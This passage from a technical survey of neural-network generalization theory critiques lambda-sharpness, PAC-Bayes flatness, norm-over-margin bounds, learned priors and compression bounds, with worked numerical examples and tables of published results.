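The inner average is over all training runs whose training set contains this example. The outer average is over the runs and the example. F(λ) is the mean of Fᵢ(λ) over the n positions.

With zero-one loss ℓ, the inner average is the share p of those runs that misclassify the example. Expanding the square for one example gives

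E[ℓ²] − 2(1 + λ)p² + (1 + λ)²p².

Since ℓ is 0 or 1, ℓ² equals ℓ and its average is p. The other two terms add up to −(1 − λ²)p², so

F(λ) = average over examples of p − (1 − λ²)p².

Suppose training error is 2% and λ = 0.5, so 1 − λ² = 0.75. If the same 2% of examples are wrong in every run, then p = 1 for those and 0 for the rest, and F is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. If instead every example is wrong in 2% of runs, F is 0.02 − 0.75 × 0.0004 = 0.0197, almost four times as large.

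The formula can also be written as p(1 − p) + λ²p². The first term is the variance of an example's loss across training runs, which is zero if the example is always classified correctly or always misclassified. The second term penalizes consistent mistakes, with weight λ². So F is low when retraining on a different sample leaves the same examples misclassified, and high when the misclassified examples change.

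Unlike curvature, F doesn't involve moving the weights, and two runs can contribute the same mistakes from minima that are far apart and have very different Hessians. A method that fits every training example in every run has F = 0, however steep its minima are. This holds even for a network that fits random labels perfectly, as Inception did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. λ-sharpness therefore fails Neyshabur and colleagues' check that a measure should be lower for true labels than for random ones. The entire difference between the two cases has to appear in the mutual information.

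### Zero λ-sharpness means zero training error

Wang and Mao remark that zero λ-sharpness is a weaker condition than interpolation, meaning that it could hold for a method that makes training errors. Their formula contradicts this. Since p² is at most p,

p − (1 − λ²)p² ≥ λ²p,

and averaging over examples shows that F(λ) is at least λ² times the training error. For any λ above 0, F can be zero only if the training error is zero. The remark would be true at λ = 0, where F is just the variance and consistent mistakes cost nothing, but the definition excludes that value.

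The same inequality shows that the two cases in the 2% example give the lowest and highest possible values of F, 0.005 and 0.0197, for a training error of 2% and λ = 0.5.

### The bound and its constants

Wang and Mao's bound on the gap is

test error − training error ≤ C₁F(λ) + I/C₂,

where I is the average over rows of the mutual information between the coin and the loss on the left-hand example. The errors are averages over training sets and runs. The positive constants C₁ and C₂ must satisfy

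e^(2C₂) + e^(−2C₂(1 + C₁λ²)) ≤ 2.

The version that uses training error alone replaces F(λ) with the training error and drops λ² from the condition. The proof uses the change of measure from PAC-Bayes theory. Let f be 2C₂ times the loss if the coin makes the example new, and −2C₂(1 + C₁) times the loss if the coin puts it in the training set. The average of f is C₂ × (test error − (1 + C₁) × training error). The change of measure bounds this by I plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ over a fresh coin flip, independent of the loss. If the loss is 0, eᶠ is 1, and if the loss is 1, its average is (e^(2C₂) + e^(−2C₂(1 + C₁)))/2, which the condition keeps at or below 1. The logarithm is therefore at most 0, and dividing by C₂ gives the bound.

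At equal C₁ and C₂, the sharpness bound is at least as tight as the bound based on training error, because F never exceeds the training error. The two bounds differ by C₁(1 − λ²) times the average of p². This difference is largest when the training runs misclassify the same examples, and it is close to zero when each example is misclassified in only a few runs.

But with C₂ = 0.2, the training-error bound holds with C₁ = 0.69, while the sharpness bound at λ = 0.5 needs C₁ = 2.77, four times as much. For a training error of 2%, the terms other than I/C₂ are as follows.

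| Term added to the training error | Same 2% always wrong | Each example wrong in 2% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ × training error, C₁ = 2.77 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| C₁ × F(0.5), C₁ = 2.77 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| C₁ × training error, C₁ = 0.69 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The sharpness bound is tighter if both bounds use 2.77, but it is no tighter than the training-error bound once the latter uses the smaller constant that is valid for it. The same holds for any C₁ and C₂ permitted in the sharpness bound, because the training-error bound is then valid with C₁λ² and the same C₂, and C₁λ² times the training error is at most C₁F(λ). This argument also proves the sharpness bound in one line, with exactly the constants that Wang and Mao obtain with a longer proof.

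No proof could widen the range of constants that works for all training methods. When each example is either always classified correctly or always misclassified across training runs, F equals λ² times the training error and the two bounds coincide. The training-error condition cannot be loosened, because any pair of constants that violates it makes the inequality false for some combination of small error rates. λ-sharpness could therefore help only under some further assumption about the training method.

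The training-error bound can be very tight. With a training error of 2%, a test error of 5% and C₂ = 0.2, I/C₂ is 0.017, and the bound on test error is 0.02 + 0.014 + 0.017, or 5.1%.

### The earlier flatness term in PAC-Bayes bounds

Wang and Mao adapted F from a PAC-Bayes bound in *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (Yang, Sun and Roy, 2019). "Fast-rate" means that the KL term shrinks like 1/n. The paper defines "h-flatness" as the average over the training examples of p − (1 − h²)p², where h plays the role of λ and p is now the share of networks drawn from the posterior Q, rather than from repeated training runs, that misclassify the example.

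If Q adds Gaussian noise to trained weights, this term is much closer to flatness in the usual sense, but it differs from expected sharpness. Suppose that the unperturbed network and its noisy copies each get 2% of the training examples wrong, but the 2% is different for each copy. Expected sharpness in zero-one loss is then zero, because the noise does not raise the error, while the h-flatness at h = 0.5 is 0.0197. Yang and colleagues call a posterior "completely flat" if all its networks make the same training mistakes. The h-flatness is then h² times the training error, so it is zero only if the training error is zero.

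For any c > 0 and h between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

test error ≤ training error + c × h-flatness + (4/(Cn)) × (3KL + ln(1/δ) + 5),

with C = 2h⁴c/(1 + 16h²c). Yang and colleagues compare this with an older fast-rate bound by Catoni, which multiplies the training error by 1 + c and adds a constant times (KL + ln(1/δ))/n. At the same c, they show that theirs is tighter if the posterior is flat, the training error is above zero and there are enough data.

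The constants undermine this comparison too, because with the published values Catoni's bound is tighter than Yang and colleagues' for every posterior. His bound can also have a factor of 1 + h²c on the training error. Since the h-flatness is at least h² times the training error, this term is then never larger than the corresponding part of their bound. The coefficient of KL/n is at most 1 + 1/(h²c) in his bound and more than 96 + 6/(h²c) in theirs. For the flat minimum in the earlier PAC-Bayes example, with a KL divergence of 2,222 and 50,000 examples, the KL term in their bound exceeds 4 for every choice of c and h, so the bound is vacuous.

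In preliminary work, Yang and colleagues found that posteriors trained to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound were not flat by their definition. They suspected that the training had underfitted the data, partly because the prior did not depend on the data distribution.

### Experiments with repeated training

Estimating F takes many training runs. Wang and Mao fixed a set of paired examples, flipped the coins repeatedly, and retrained each time by minimizing cross-entropy. They recorded the zero-one loss on each example in the runs that had trained on it.

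Their first experiment used a linear classifier on artificial data with five features and either two or ten classes, which were separable or overlapping. They trained it 5,000 times per setting, using 100 sequences of coin flips for each of 50 sets of pairs. With two separable classes, their bound based on variance nearly coincided with the true gap. This bound replaces F with the average squared difference between the loss on each training example and 1 + γ times the training error of the same run, where γ is a chosen number between 0 and 1. It was almost indistinguishable from the bound that uses F in the main experiments. Ten overlapping classes were harder, and only a square-root bound based on the loss difference stayed below 1 at every sample size, although the sharpness bound was competitive with it above 50 examples.

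They then trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s (150 runs) and fine-tuned ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10 (80 runs). On both tasks, the sharpness or variance bound was much tighter than Hellström and Durisi's 2022 bound, previously the tightest available for small but non-zero training errors. When they trained the small network with noise added to each gradient step, the sharpness bound was again tighter than Hellström and Durisi's, but for the first few epochs it was looser than an older bound designed for that training method.

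These results do not show that measuring sharpness helped. The training-error bound in the main comparison was a simplified formula,

test error ≤ training error + 4I + 4√(training error × I),

which covers only part of the permitted range of constants. At zero training error it gives 4I, while the full range gives 2I/ln 2, or about 2.9I. The sharpness bound also gives 2.9I there, but F is zero, so its whole advantage comes from better constants.

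A further comparison on the artificial data fixed C₁ = 3 and C₂ = 0.3 for all the bounds. The sharpness bound was clearly the lowest, and the only one below 1 for ten overlapping classes. But the sharpness bound is proved at these values only if λ is at least 0.79. With C₂ = 0.3, the training-error bound can also use C₁ = 1.88 instead of 3, which would make it at least as tight as the sharpness bound in all these settings.

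## How sharpness relates to norms and margins

Bounds based on weight norms and margins are the main alternative to sharpness bounds. Computing norms and margins requires only one trained network, while estimating λ-sharpness takes many training runs. For a linear classifier, the two kinds of bound coincide because the margin determines how much noise the classifier tolerates. For deep networks, norms bound sharpness only through a worst-case argument, and the bound is very loose.

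### Dividing the norm by the margin

Two norms of a weight matrix W appear in most of these bounds. The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm, ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For the 100 × 100 identity matrix, the Frobenius norm is 10 and the spectral norm is 1.

A path norm multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output, then adds up the products (ℓ₁) or their squares (ℓ₂). In a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, with incoming weights 3 and 2 and outgoing weights 1 and 0.5, the products are 3 and 1, so the ℓ₁ sum is 4 and the ℓ₂ sum is 10. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it changes neither the products nor the function the network computes.

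In their 2017 comparison of measures, Neyshabur and colleagues express the bounds as capacities. A capacity is roughly the number of training examples needed before test error comes close to training error, so the gap is bounded by about √(capacity/n). For a ReLU network with d layers with weight matrices W₁, …, W_d, hᵢ units in layer i and margin γ, the capacities are proportional to the following:

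| Norm | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Frobenius | product over layers of 4‖Wᵢ‖_F², divided by γ² |
| Spectral | product over layers of hᵢ‖Wᵢ‖₂², divided by γ² |
| ℓ₁ path | (sum over paths of the product of 2\|weight\|)², divided by γ² |
| ℓ₂ path | sum over paths of the product of 4hᵢ × weight², divided by γ² |

The smallest training margin would depend on a single example, so for γ they use the margin that 95% of the training examples exceed.

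Dividing by the margin γ cancels the effect of rescaling the weights, which changes the norm but not the predicted labels. In a ten-layer ReLU network without bias terms, halving every weight divides both the product of the layer norms and every margin by 1,024, so their ratio stays the same.

Once a network fits all its training examples, larger scores still lower the cross-entropy loss, so training keeps scaling up the weights and the final norm mostly reflects how long training ran. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore call it meaningless to compare the raw norms of networks trained with different optimization methods.

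### The linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier computes the score w·x and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. If the true label is y, the margin is γ = y(w·x). Gaussian noise v with standard deviation σ changes the margin by y(v·x), which is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖x‖. The noisy classifier therefore mislabels the example with probability

Φ(−γ/(σ‖x‖)),

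where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If w fits every training example, the average of these probabilities is the expected sharpness of the zero-one loss. It depends on the weights only through the margins.

Suppose n = 10,000, ‖w‖ = 10, and every training example has length 1 and margin 1. With σ = 0.5 the margin is two standard deviations of the noise, so the noisy training error is Φ(−2) = 0.023. The KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²) = 200, which gives a complexity term of about 0.10 at δ = 0.05. McAllester's bound on the noisy classifier's test error is then about 0.125. The bound is slightly higher at nearby noise levels, at 0.13 for σ = 0.4 and 0.14 for σ = 0.67.

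To turn this into a margin bound, write σ = γ/(t‖x‖), so that the margin covers t standard deviations of the noise. The bound becomes

noisy test error ≤ Φ(−t) + √( (t²‖w‖²‖x‖²/(2γ²) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

The bound no longer depends on the noise level, and it depends on the weights only through ‖w‖‖x‖/γ, the norm divided by the margin. As before, a rigorous version needs a list of σ values fixed in advance. The majority vote of the noisy copies is the same classifier as w, so the test error of w is at most twice the bound, or 0.25.

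Multiplying w by a constant changes the curvature but not the ratio of norm to margin, so the best bound stays the same. With cross-entropy, the trace of the Hessian for this classifier is the average of q(1 − q)‖x‖², where q is the probability on the correct class. If all margins are 1, multiplying w by 10 lowers the trace from 0.197 to 0.000045. A low trace may therefore mean only that the weights are large.

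### From spectral norms to sharpness

A deep network has no such formula, because noise in one layer passes through all the later ones. Neyshabur and colleagues, in the paper with the margin lemma, bound its effect layer by layer. Let Uᵢ be the perturbation of Wᵢ, with ‖Uᵢ‖₂ at most ‖Wᵢ‖₂/d, and let every input have length at most B. Their perturbation lemma states that the output changes by at most

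e × B × (‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_d‖₂) × (‖U₁‖₂/‖W₁‖₂ + … + ‖U_d‖₂/‖W_d‖₂),

where e ≈ 2.718.

The proof follows the change through the network. At each layer it has two sources:

- The change that arrives from below passes through the perturbed weights, which stretch it by at most ‖Wᵢ‖₂ + ‖Uᵢ‖₂.
- The new perturbation acts on the original signal and adds at most ‖Uᵢ‖₂ times the signal's length, which is at most B times the spectral norms of the earlier layers.

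ReLU units never enlarge a difference, so they do not add to the total. Since ‖Uᵢ‖₂ is at most ‖Wᵢ‖₂/d, each perturbed layer can stretch a difference by at most (1 + 1/d)‖Wᵢ‖₂. Over d layers, the factors of (1 + 1/d) multiply to less than e.

The lemma limits the sharpness of the network's outputs, and the margin lemma converts this into a bound on test error. For layers of at most h units, this leads to a bound on the test error of the trained network: the share of training examples with margin at most γ, plus a term of order

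√( B²d²h ln(dh) × ∏‖Wᵢ‖₂² × Σ(‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖₂²) / (γ²n) ),

with a smaller logarithmic term left out. For a single layer the spectral norms cancel, leaving B²‖W‖_F²/γ² times a factor for the width, much as in the linear case. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a bound with the same product of spectral norms in 2017 using a different method, and their improved version is the tighter of the two.

### Why the worst case is so loose

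In a network with five layers of 100 units and orthogonal weight matrices, every spectral norm is 1 and every Frobenius norm is 10. If inputs have length 1 and the margin γ is 1, the constants in the proof limit the noise to σ ≈ 0.00017, while the typical weight size is 0.1. The KL divergence is then about 8.4 billion, and the bound falls below 1 only with more than 130 billion training examples.

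Some of this comes from the margin lemma's requirement that its condition hold for every possible input. In this example, noise in one layer typically changes the output for a signal of length 1 by about 10σ, but the proof allows for a change of 39σ.

The product of spectral norms is 1 here, but it can loosen the bound as the network gets deeper. If each layer can double the length of some particular vector but leaves typical signals at about the same length, the product is 1,024 for 10 layers and about a million for 20. The lemma allows for a signal that every layer doubles, although real inputs may never produce one. The KL divergence grows with the square of the product, so it rises by a factor of about a million for 10 layers and a trillion for 20.

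Even if the product is 1, the bound is tighter than one based on counting weights only when ‖Wᵢ‖_F is well below √(h/d) × ‖Wᵢ‖₂. This requires each matrix to stretch a few directions much more than the rest. Orthogonal matrices stretch all directions equally, so they don't meet this condition. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that norm bounds can't be expected to improve on weight counting for unstructured random weights either.

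One response is to use less noise in sensitive directions and more in flat ones, as Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*. They represent the network's sensitivity with a matrix A such that a weight change u moves the scores by at most ‖Au‖, then derive the noise distribution that keeps the KL term low. If the outputs are sensitive to only a few directions in each layer, the factor h ln(dh) shrinks to the number of classes. With d = 5 layers of h = 1,000 units and ten classes, it falls from about 8,500 to 10.

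But A has to be valid for every input. When the architecture does not guarantee the structure, Yi and colleagues treat all directions in a layer alike, and the factor becomes h², or a million, which is worse than the factor in the 2017 bound. The product of spectral norms remains in either case.

### A bound without the product of norms

The 2017 comparison contains a theorem, its Theorem 1, that avoids multiplying norms across layers. Neyshabur and colleagues assume three conditions on how the network behaves at the inputs:

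- Successive layers must not nearly cancel each other. If one layer sends its signal mostly into directions that the next layer ignores, the output is small even though both layers have large weights, and slight noise can swamp it. A number μ measures how far the network is from this situation, and larger values are better.
- Few units may be close to the point where a ReLU switches on or off. The share of units within a distance τ of that point must be at most C₂τ.
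- No unit may have incoming weights much larger than the average for its layer. Otherwise, noise could switch on an inactive unit with huge weights. The constant here is C₃.

Under these conditions, they bound the gap between the noisy network's test loss and the trained network's training loss. If the noise in each layer is proportional to the typical size of its weights, the bound is roughly

(a constant that depends on C₂ and C₃) × σ × average output size + √( (d²p/(μ⁴σ²) + ln(2n/δ)) / n ),

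where p is the number of weights and σ now sets the noise relative to the weights. The first term limits expected sharpness. Depth enters the second term as a factor of d, compared with a product that can grow exponentially. (The theorem covers a surrogate loss that changes gradually with the scores, not the zero-one loss. Noise scaled to the trained weights also requires a prior chosen from a preset list.)

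A ten-layer network with 1,000 units per layer, trained on MNIST, met the conditions with μ of at least 1/4, C₂ of at most 5 and C₃ of at most 3. So the conditions are realistic, but the bound is still not useful. This network has more than 10 million weights, and with 60,000 examples the second term is about 2,000/σ. Raising σ enough to shrink that term makes the first term very large. The layer norms cancel out of the bound, which instead depends on the number of weights, the quantity that norm bounds were meant to replace.

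### What the 2017 experiments found

Neyshabur and colleagues tested the norms in the same experiments where sharpness alone had done poorly. They trained with stochastic gradient descent on batches of 64 and, when the network could fit all the data, continued until the cross-entropy fell below 0.0001. They estimated worst-case sharpness with 2,000 steps of gradient ascent and expected sharpness by averaging over 1,000 random perturbations.

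On CIFAR-10, all four norms divided by the margin were higher for random labels than for true labels. The difference grew with the number of training examples, most clearly for the Frobenius and ℓ₂ path norms. A good measure should behave this way, because every extra random label has to be memorized, while true labels share a pattern.

The norms also rose with test error when the training set included randomly labelled images.

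None of the measures fully explained why wider two-layer networks do better on MNIST, where 32 hidden units are already enough to fit the training data. All the norm measures fell up to 128 units, but the Frobenius and ℓ₁ path norms rose beyond that. The ℓ₂ path norm looked better, but the capacity measure based on it also includes the number of hidden units, and with that factor it fails too. The same is true of the spectral norm, which rose somewhat beyond 512 units even without that factor.

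| Experiment | Norm over margin | Worst-case sharpness | Expected sharpness with norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True against random labels | Correct order for all four norms | Wrong order on the smaller subsets | Correct order |
| Randomly labelled images added | Rose with test error | Tracked test error poorly | Rose with test error |
| Wider networks on MNIST | Worked up to 128 units | Not discussed | Worked up to 128 units |

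These results support combining sharpness with a norm, but only modestly. The experiments used one optimizer with fixed settings, and the networks differed in their labels or width, so the results did not show whether the norms would still predict test error when the training method changed.

### Norm bounds that grow with the training set

A bound on test error should shrink as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* by training five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, one example at a time. They stopped training when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so the margin was the same for every sample size.

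As the number of training examples n increased, test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43. But the distance of the weights from their random starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The two spectral-norm bounds of 2017, in versions that use the distance from initialization, therefore grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, test error falls to about 30% of its former value, while these bounds become at least 6.6 times larger. A bound based on the number of weights does shrink, as 1/√n.

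The growth depends on the training settings. With batches of 32, the bounds shrank as n^−0.23, more slowly than test error, which fell as n^−0.44. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, reducing the batch size lowered test error slightly but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. The bounds did better for shallower networks, but even with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units they stayed almost constant as n grew.

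Cross-entropy pushes the weights towards infinity, but this is not the only reason the distance from initialization grows. Under squared loss, which has a minimum at a finite distance, it still grew roughly as n^0.35.

The same experiments reveal a conflict between norms and flatness. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initialization on independent samples. Test error stayed the same along the straight line between their final weights, so both networks lay in one broad basin. The distance between them grew with n. Under the flat-minima account, a wider basin should mean lower test error, but the larger distance increases a norm bound on that error.

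They also constructed a linear problem in which the norm has to grow. A few coordinates of each input carry the label, and a very large number of others contain only noise. One pass of gradient descent learns the label direction and also adds the noise from every training example to the weights. The margin on a training example is about 36, of which 32 comes from the overlap between the weights and that example's own noise. The margin on a new example is about 4, which is enough for a tiny test error if there are many more noise coordinates than examples.

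The linear bound applies directly to this classifier. The weight norm is about 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so the norm divided by the margin grows like √n and cancels the √n in the denominator. The bound is then at least Φ(−t) + 0.47t, which is no lower than 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip, for every noise level and number of examples.

Better norms would not help. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example produces a dataset that is exactly as likely as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A bound that holds in both directions, for nearly all datasets and every classifier that training might produce, has to cover cases like this one, where error is 100% on the dataset and almost zero on test data, so it has to permit a gap of nearly 1. The paper extends this argument to PAC-Bayes bounds, but does not rule out better results for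 networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

### Norm bounds since then

Later work has found that norms also change greatly with changes in training that hardly affect test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST with different numbers of examples. With gradient descent plus momentum, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, and the same learning rate of 0.01, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised the starting value to between 100,000 and a million, and the norm then fell by four orders of magnitude. Dividing by the margin did not remove these differences.

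Zhang and Louis relate this to linear regression, where the same norm can keep growing with the sample size or level off, depending on which of the many exact solutions the training method selects.

Adding sharpness to the norm removed some of this instability. A PAC-Bayes measure that combines the weight norm with the noise a network tolerates was much less sensitive to the optimizer. But it took nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder and its test error falls more slowly as the training set grows.

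Norm bounds have improved most for two-layer networks. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained bounds below 1 for networks with up to 262,144 hidden units and more than 200 million weights. Their path norm multiplies each hidden unit's outgoing weight by the distance its incoming weights have moved from initialization, and sums the products. *Bound to Disagree*, a 2026 paper on a different kind of guarantee, still describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous.

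Matching each unit's movement with its own outgoing weight matters most when few units move. If all the outgoing weights are equal and only one of 262,144 units has moved, this path norm is 512 times smaller than the product of Frobenius norms that earlier bounds used. Lei and Xie compared their bound with earlier ones on two tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and airplanes from automobiles, and only theirs stayed below 1 at every network width they tested.

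With two balanced classes, however, guessing gives an error of 50%, so a bound below 1 need not guarantee better results than guessing. Lei and Xie also trained briefly, for at most 20 epochs on the digits and 50 on the photographs, with a small learning rate that tends to keep the weights near their starting point. They varied the width but kept the number of examples fixed, so they did not test whether the bound shrinks with more data when training is longer and uses smaller batches, the setting in which the earlier bounds grew.

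## How tight the bounds are on real networks

Most sharpness bounds are vacuous on deep networks, as are most norm bounds. A few fall below 1, but not always because of flatness. Some rely on a prior learned from data, some on compressing the weights, and the tightest closely resemble an ordinary held-out test.

### SAM's theorem on a WideResNet

In the proof of the theorem behind SAM, Foret and colleagues note that the bound is vacuous whenever

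‖w‖² > ρ²(exp(4n/p) − 1),

where n is the number of training examples and p the number of weights. One of the networks they trained on CIFAR-10 was WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36.5 million weights, and they used ρ = 0.05. With n = 50,000, 4n/p is 0.0055, so the bound becomes vacuous once the weight norm passes 0.0037. A network with that norm would have weights of about 0.0000006 on average. With a norm of 20, the theorem's square-root term is about 94. SAM still lowered this network's test error from 3.5% to 2.7%, but the theorem cannot account for the improvement.

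The term is so large because every weight adds to it. The proof uses the same tiny noise for all the weights, and for a norm of 20, a prior wide enough to cover the trained weights is 400 times as wide as the noise. Each weight then adds ln 400 ≈ 6 to the KL divergence. With 50,000 examples, McAllester's bound is vacuous once the KL divergence reaches about 100,000, which is less than 0.003 per weight.

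If a weight barely affects the predictions, its noise could be as wide as the prior, and that width would then add nothing to the bound. Using this to tighten a bound requires a separate noise level for each weight.

### Fitting the noise to the network

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, let an optimizer choose those noise levels. Their prior is a Gaussian centred on weights w₀, with variance λ for every weight. The posterior is centred on w and has its own variance sᵢ for weight i. The KL divergence is the sum over all weights of

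½(sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ)) + (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²/2λ.

The first part is zero if sᵢ = λ and about 1.8 if sᵢ is a hundredth of λ. The bound can therefore stay small despite a few steep directions, as long as most weights tolerate noise close to the prior's width.

They first trained a network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Starting from its weights, they minimized the bound over w, all the sᵢ and λ, with a smooth surrogate in place of the zero-one loss. At each step they drew fresh noise and followed the gradient at the perturbed weights. After 200,000 steps they rounded λ to a value from a preset list, estimated the noisy network's training error from 150,000 draws of the noise, and computed the bound in its tighter kl form.

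Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the random initial weights because of symmetries in the network. Reordering the hidden units in a layer changes the weights but not the function, and a prior centred at zero spreads its probability over all the orderings. They point out that accounting for a set of such symmetries can lower the KL divergence by at most the logarithm of the number of symmetries. For 600 units that is ln(600!) ≈ 3,240, which is large compared with the totals they obtained, but averaging over so many orderings is not feasible. Training mostly preserves the ordering of the initial weights, so centring the prior on them gave much better bounds than centring it at zero.

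The task was to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 55,000 training images. Before the noise was added, the networks had training errors of at most 0.2% on true labels and 0.7% on random ones.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, trained network | Training error with noise | Test error with noise | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
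| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

The smallest bound, 16.1%, is almost five times the noisy network's test error, but it is well below the 50% error of random guessing. The KL divergence is about 0.011 per weight, compared with 6 in the SAM example.

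Bounds that count parameters do far worse. They depend on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights. With 784 inputs, a first hidden layer of 72 units has 56,448 weights, more than the 55,000 training images. The best known upper limits on the VC dimension of the networks in the table run from 26 million to 187 million. Even without constants and logarithms, the smallest of these limits gives a bound of √(26 million/55,000), or about 22.

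Flatness partly explains why these bounds are tight. With true labels, the optimizer found wide regions of low error near the SGD solution. With random labels, the KL divergence was about 40 times larger for the same architecture, even though the optimizer let the training error rise to 11%. But the KL divergence also includes the distance from the initial weights, and Dziugaite and Roy report only the total. The optimizer also moved the centre w, which they say was necessary for bounds this tight. They checked that the SGD weights remained inside the final noise distribution, but this check is lenient because almost every draw lies far from the centre in hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

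### Training on the bound

One can minimize a bound after training or use it as the training objective from the start. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) lists the bounds on test error that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained the second way. With a prior that did not depend on the data, their bound was 21.7% on the full ten-class MNIST task and 90.0% on CIFAR-10, which is the error rate of random guessing.

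Noise in the weights reduces accuracy much more on harder tasks. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell to 67%. If the weights were at a distance of 20 from the centre of the prior, the KL divergence at that σ would be 2 million, 20 times what 50,000 examples allow. The noise did less damage to the features in the last hidden layer, where a classifier that looked up the nearest training examples kept 84% accuracy. The final linear layer therefore seems to be more fragile, and a PAC-Bayes bound on the whole network has to account for that.

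*Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on the bound also tends to raise test error compared with well-tuned ordinary training. Most such methods clip the cross-entropy. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, two existing bounds for unclipped losses were 5.17 and 5.08, and they hardly fell during training. Both exceed the cross-entropy of an untrained network, which is 2.30, so they were of little use as training objectives. The paper's own method trains the prior and the posterior together and roughly matches the test accuracy of tuned ordinary training. It estimates a constant in the bound from the training data, so the bound works as a training objective but is not a strict guarantee.

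### Learning the prior from part of the data

The largest improvements came from learning the prior on part of the training set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues lowered the MNIST bound from 21.7% to 1.5% and the CIFAR-10 bound from 90.0% to 16.7% this way.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that this kind of tightness explains little. An ordinary network trained on the first part of the data is already good, and the second stage barely changes it. As the KL divergence approaches zero, the bound reduces to

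test error ≤ error on the held-back part + √((ln(Dm/δ) + 2)/(2m − 1)),

where D is the number of weights and m the number of held-back examples. With 10 million weights, 25,000 held-back examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.025. This is essentially a test on held-out data. When they applied such a check directly to the network at the centre of the prior, with no second stage at all, the result was competitive with earlier PAC-Bayes bounds that used learned priors, or better.

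Recent experiments fit this account. *Bound to Disagree* centres the prior on a ResNet-18 trained on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training data. The final noisy network had a test error of 11.3% and a bound of 14.0%, with a KL divergence of only 1.6. The logarithmic term for 99% confidence in McAllester's bound is about 10, so the KL divergence adds little. Noise tolerance still keeps the noisy network accurate, but almost all the learning happened while training the prior's centre, which doesn't add to the KL divergence.

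Another approach is to learn the prior from all the data with differentially private training, which adds enough noise to hide the influence of any single example. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) obtains non-vacuous bounds this way for overparameterized deep networks on MNIST.

### Compressing the weights

Compression bounds derive from the description-length theorem, whose square-root term grows with the length of a network's codeword. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) trained and compressed networks with a standard pipeline. Its bound on ImageNet test error was 96.5%, compared with the 99.9% error of guessing among 1,000 classes.

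The paper estimates that the bound would be tight if a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy could be compressed to 30 KiB, or about 246,000 bits. With 1.28 million training images, the bound's square-root term would then be 0.26. Adding the 10% training error gives a bound of 36% for a true error of 30%. At the 358 KB that the method actually reached, the square-root term alone is about 0.9.

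Lotfi and colleagues compress much further by training fewer numbers. They write the weights as θ₀ + Pu, where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and u is a short vector, and they train only u. They then round each entry of u to one of a few learned values and store the result in a code that uses fewer bits for common values. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the compressed size was 0.38 KB and the bound was 11.6%. With priors that did not depend on the data, their bounds were 58.2% on CIFAR-10, 94.6% on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 93.5% on ImageNet.

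These bounds correctly give no guarantee when the labels are random. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every bound rose to 100%, because a network that fitted the shuffled labels took more space to store than the training set. Shuffling the pixels made convolutional networks much harder to compress.

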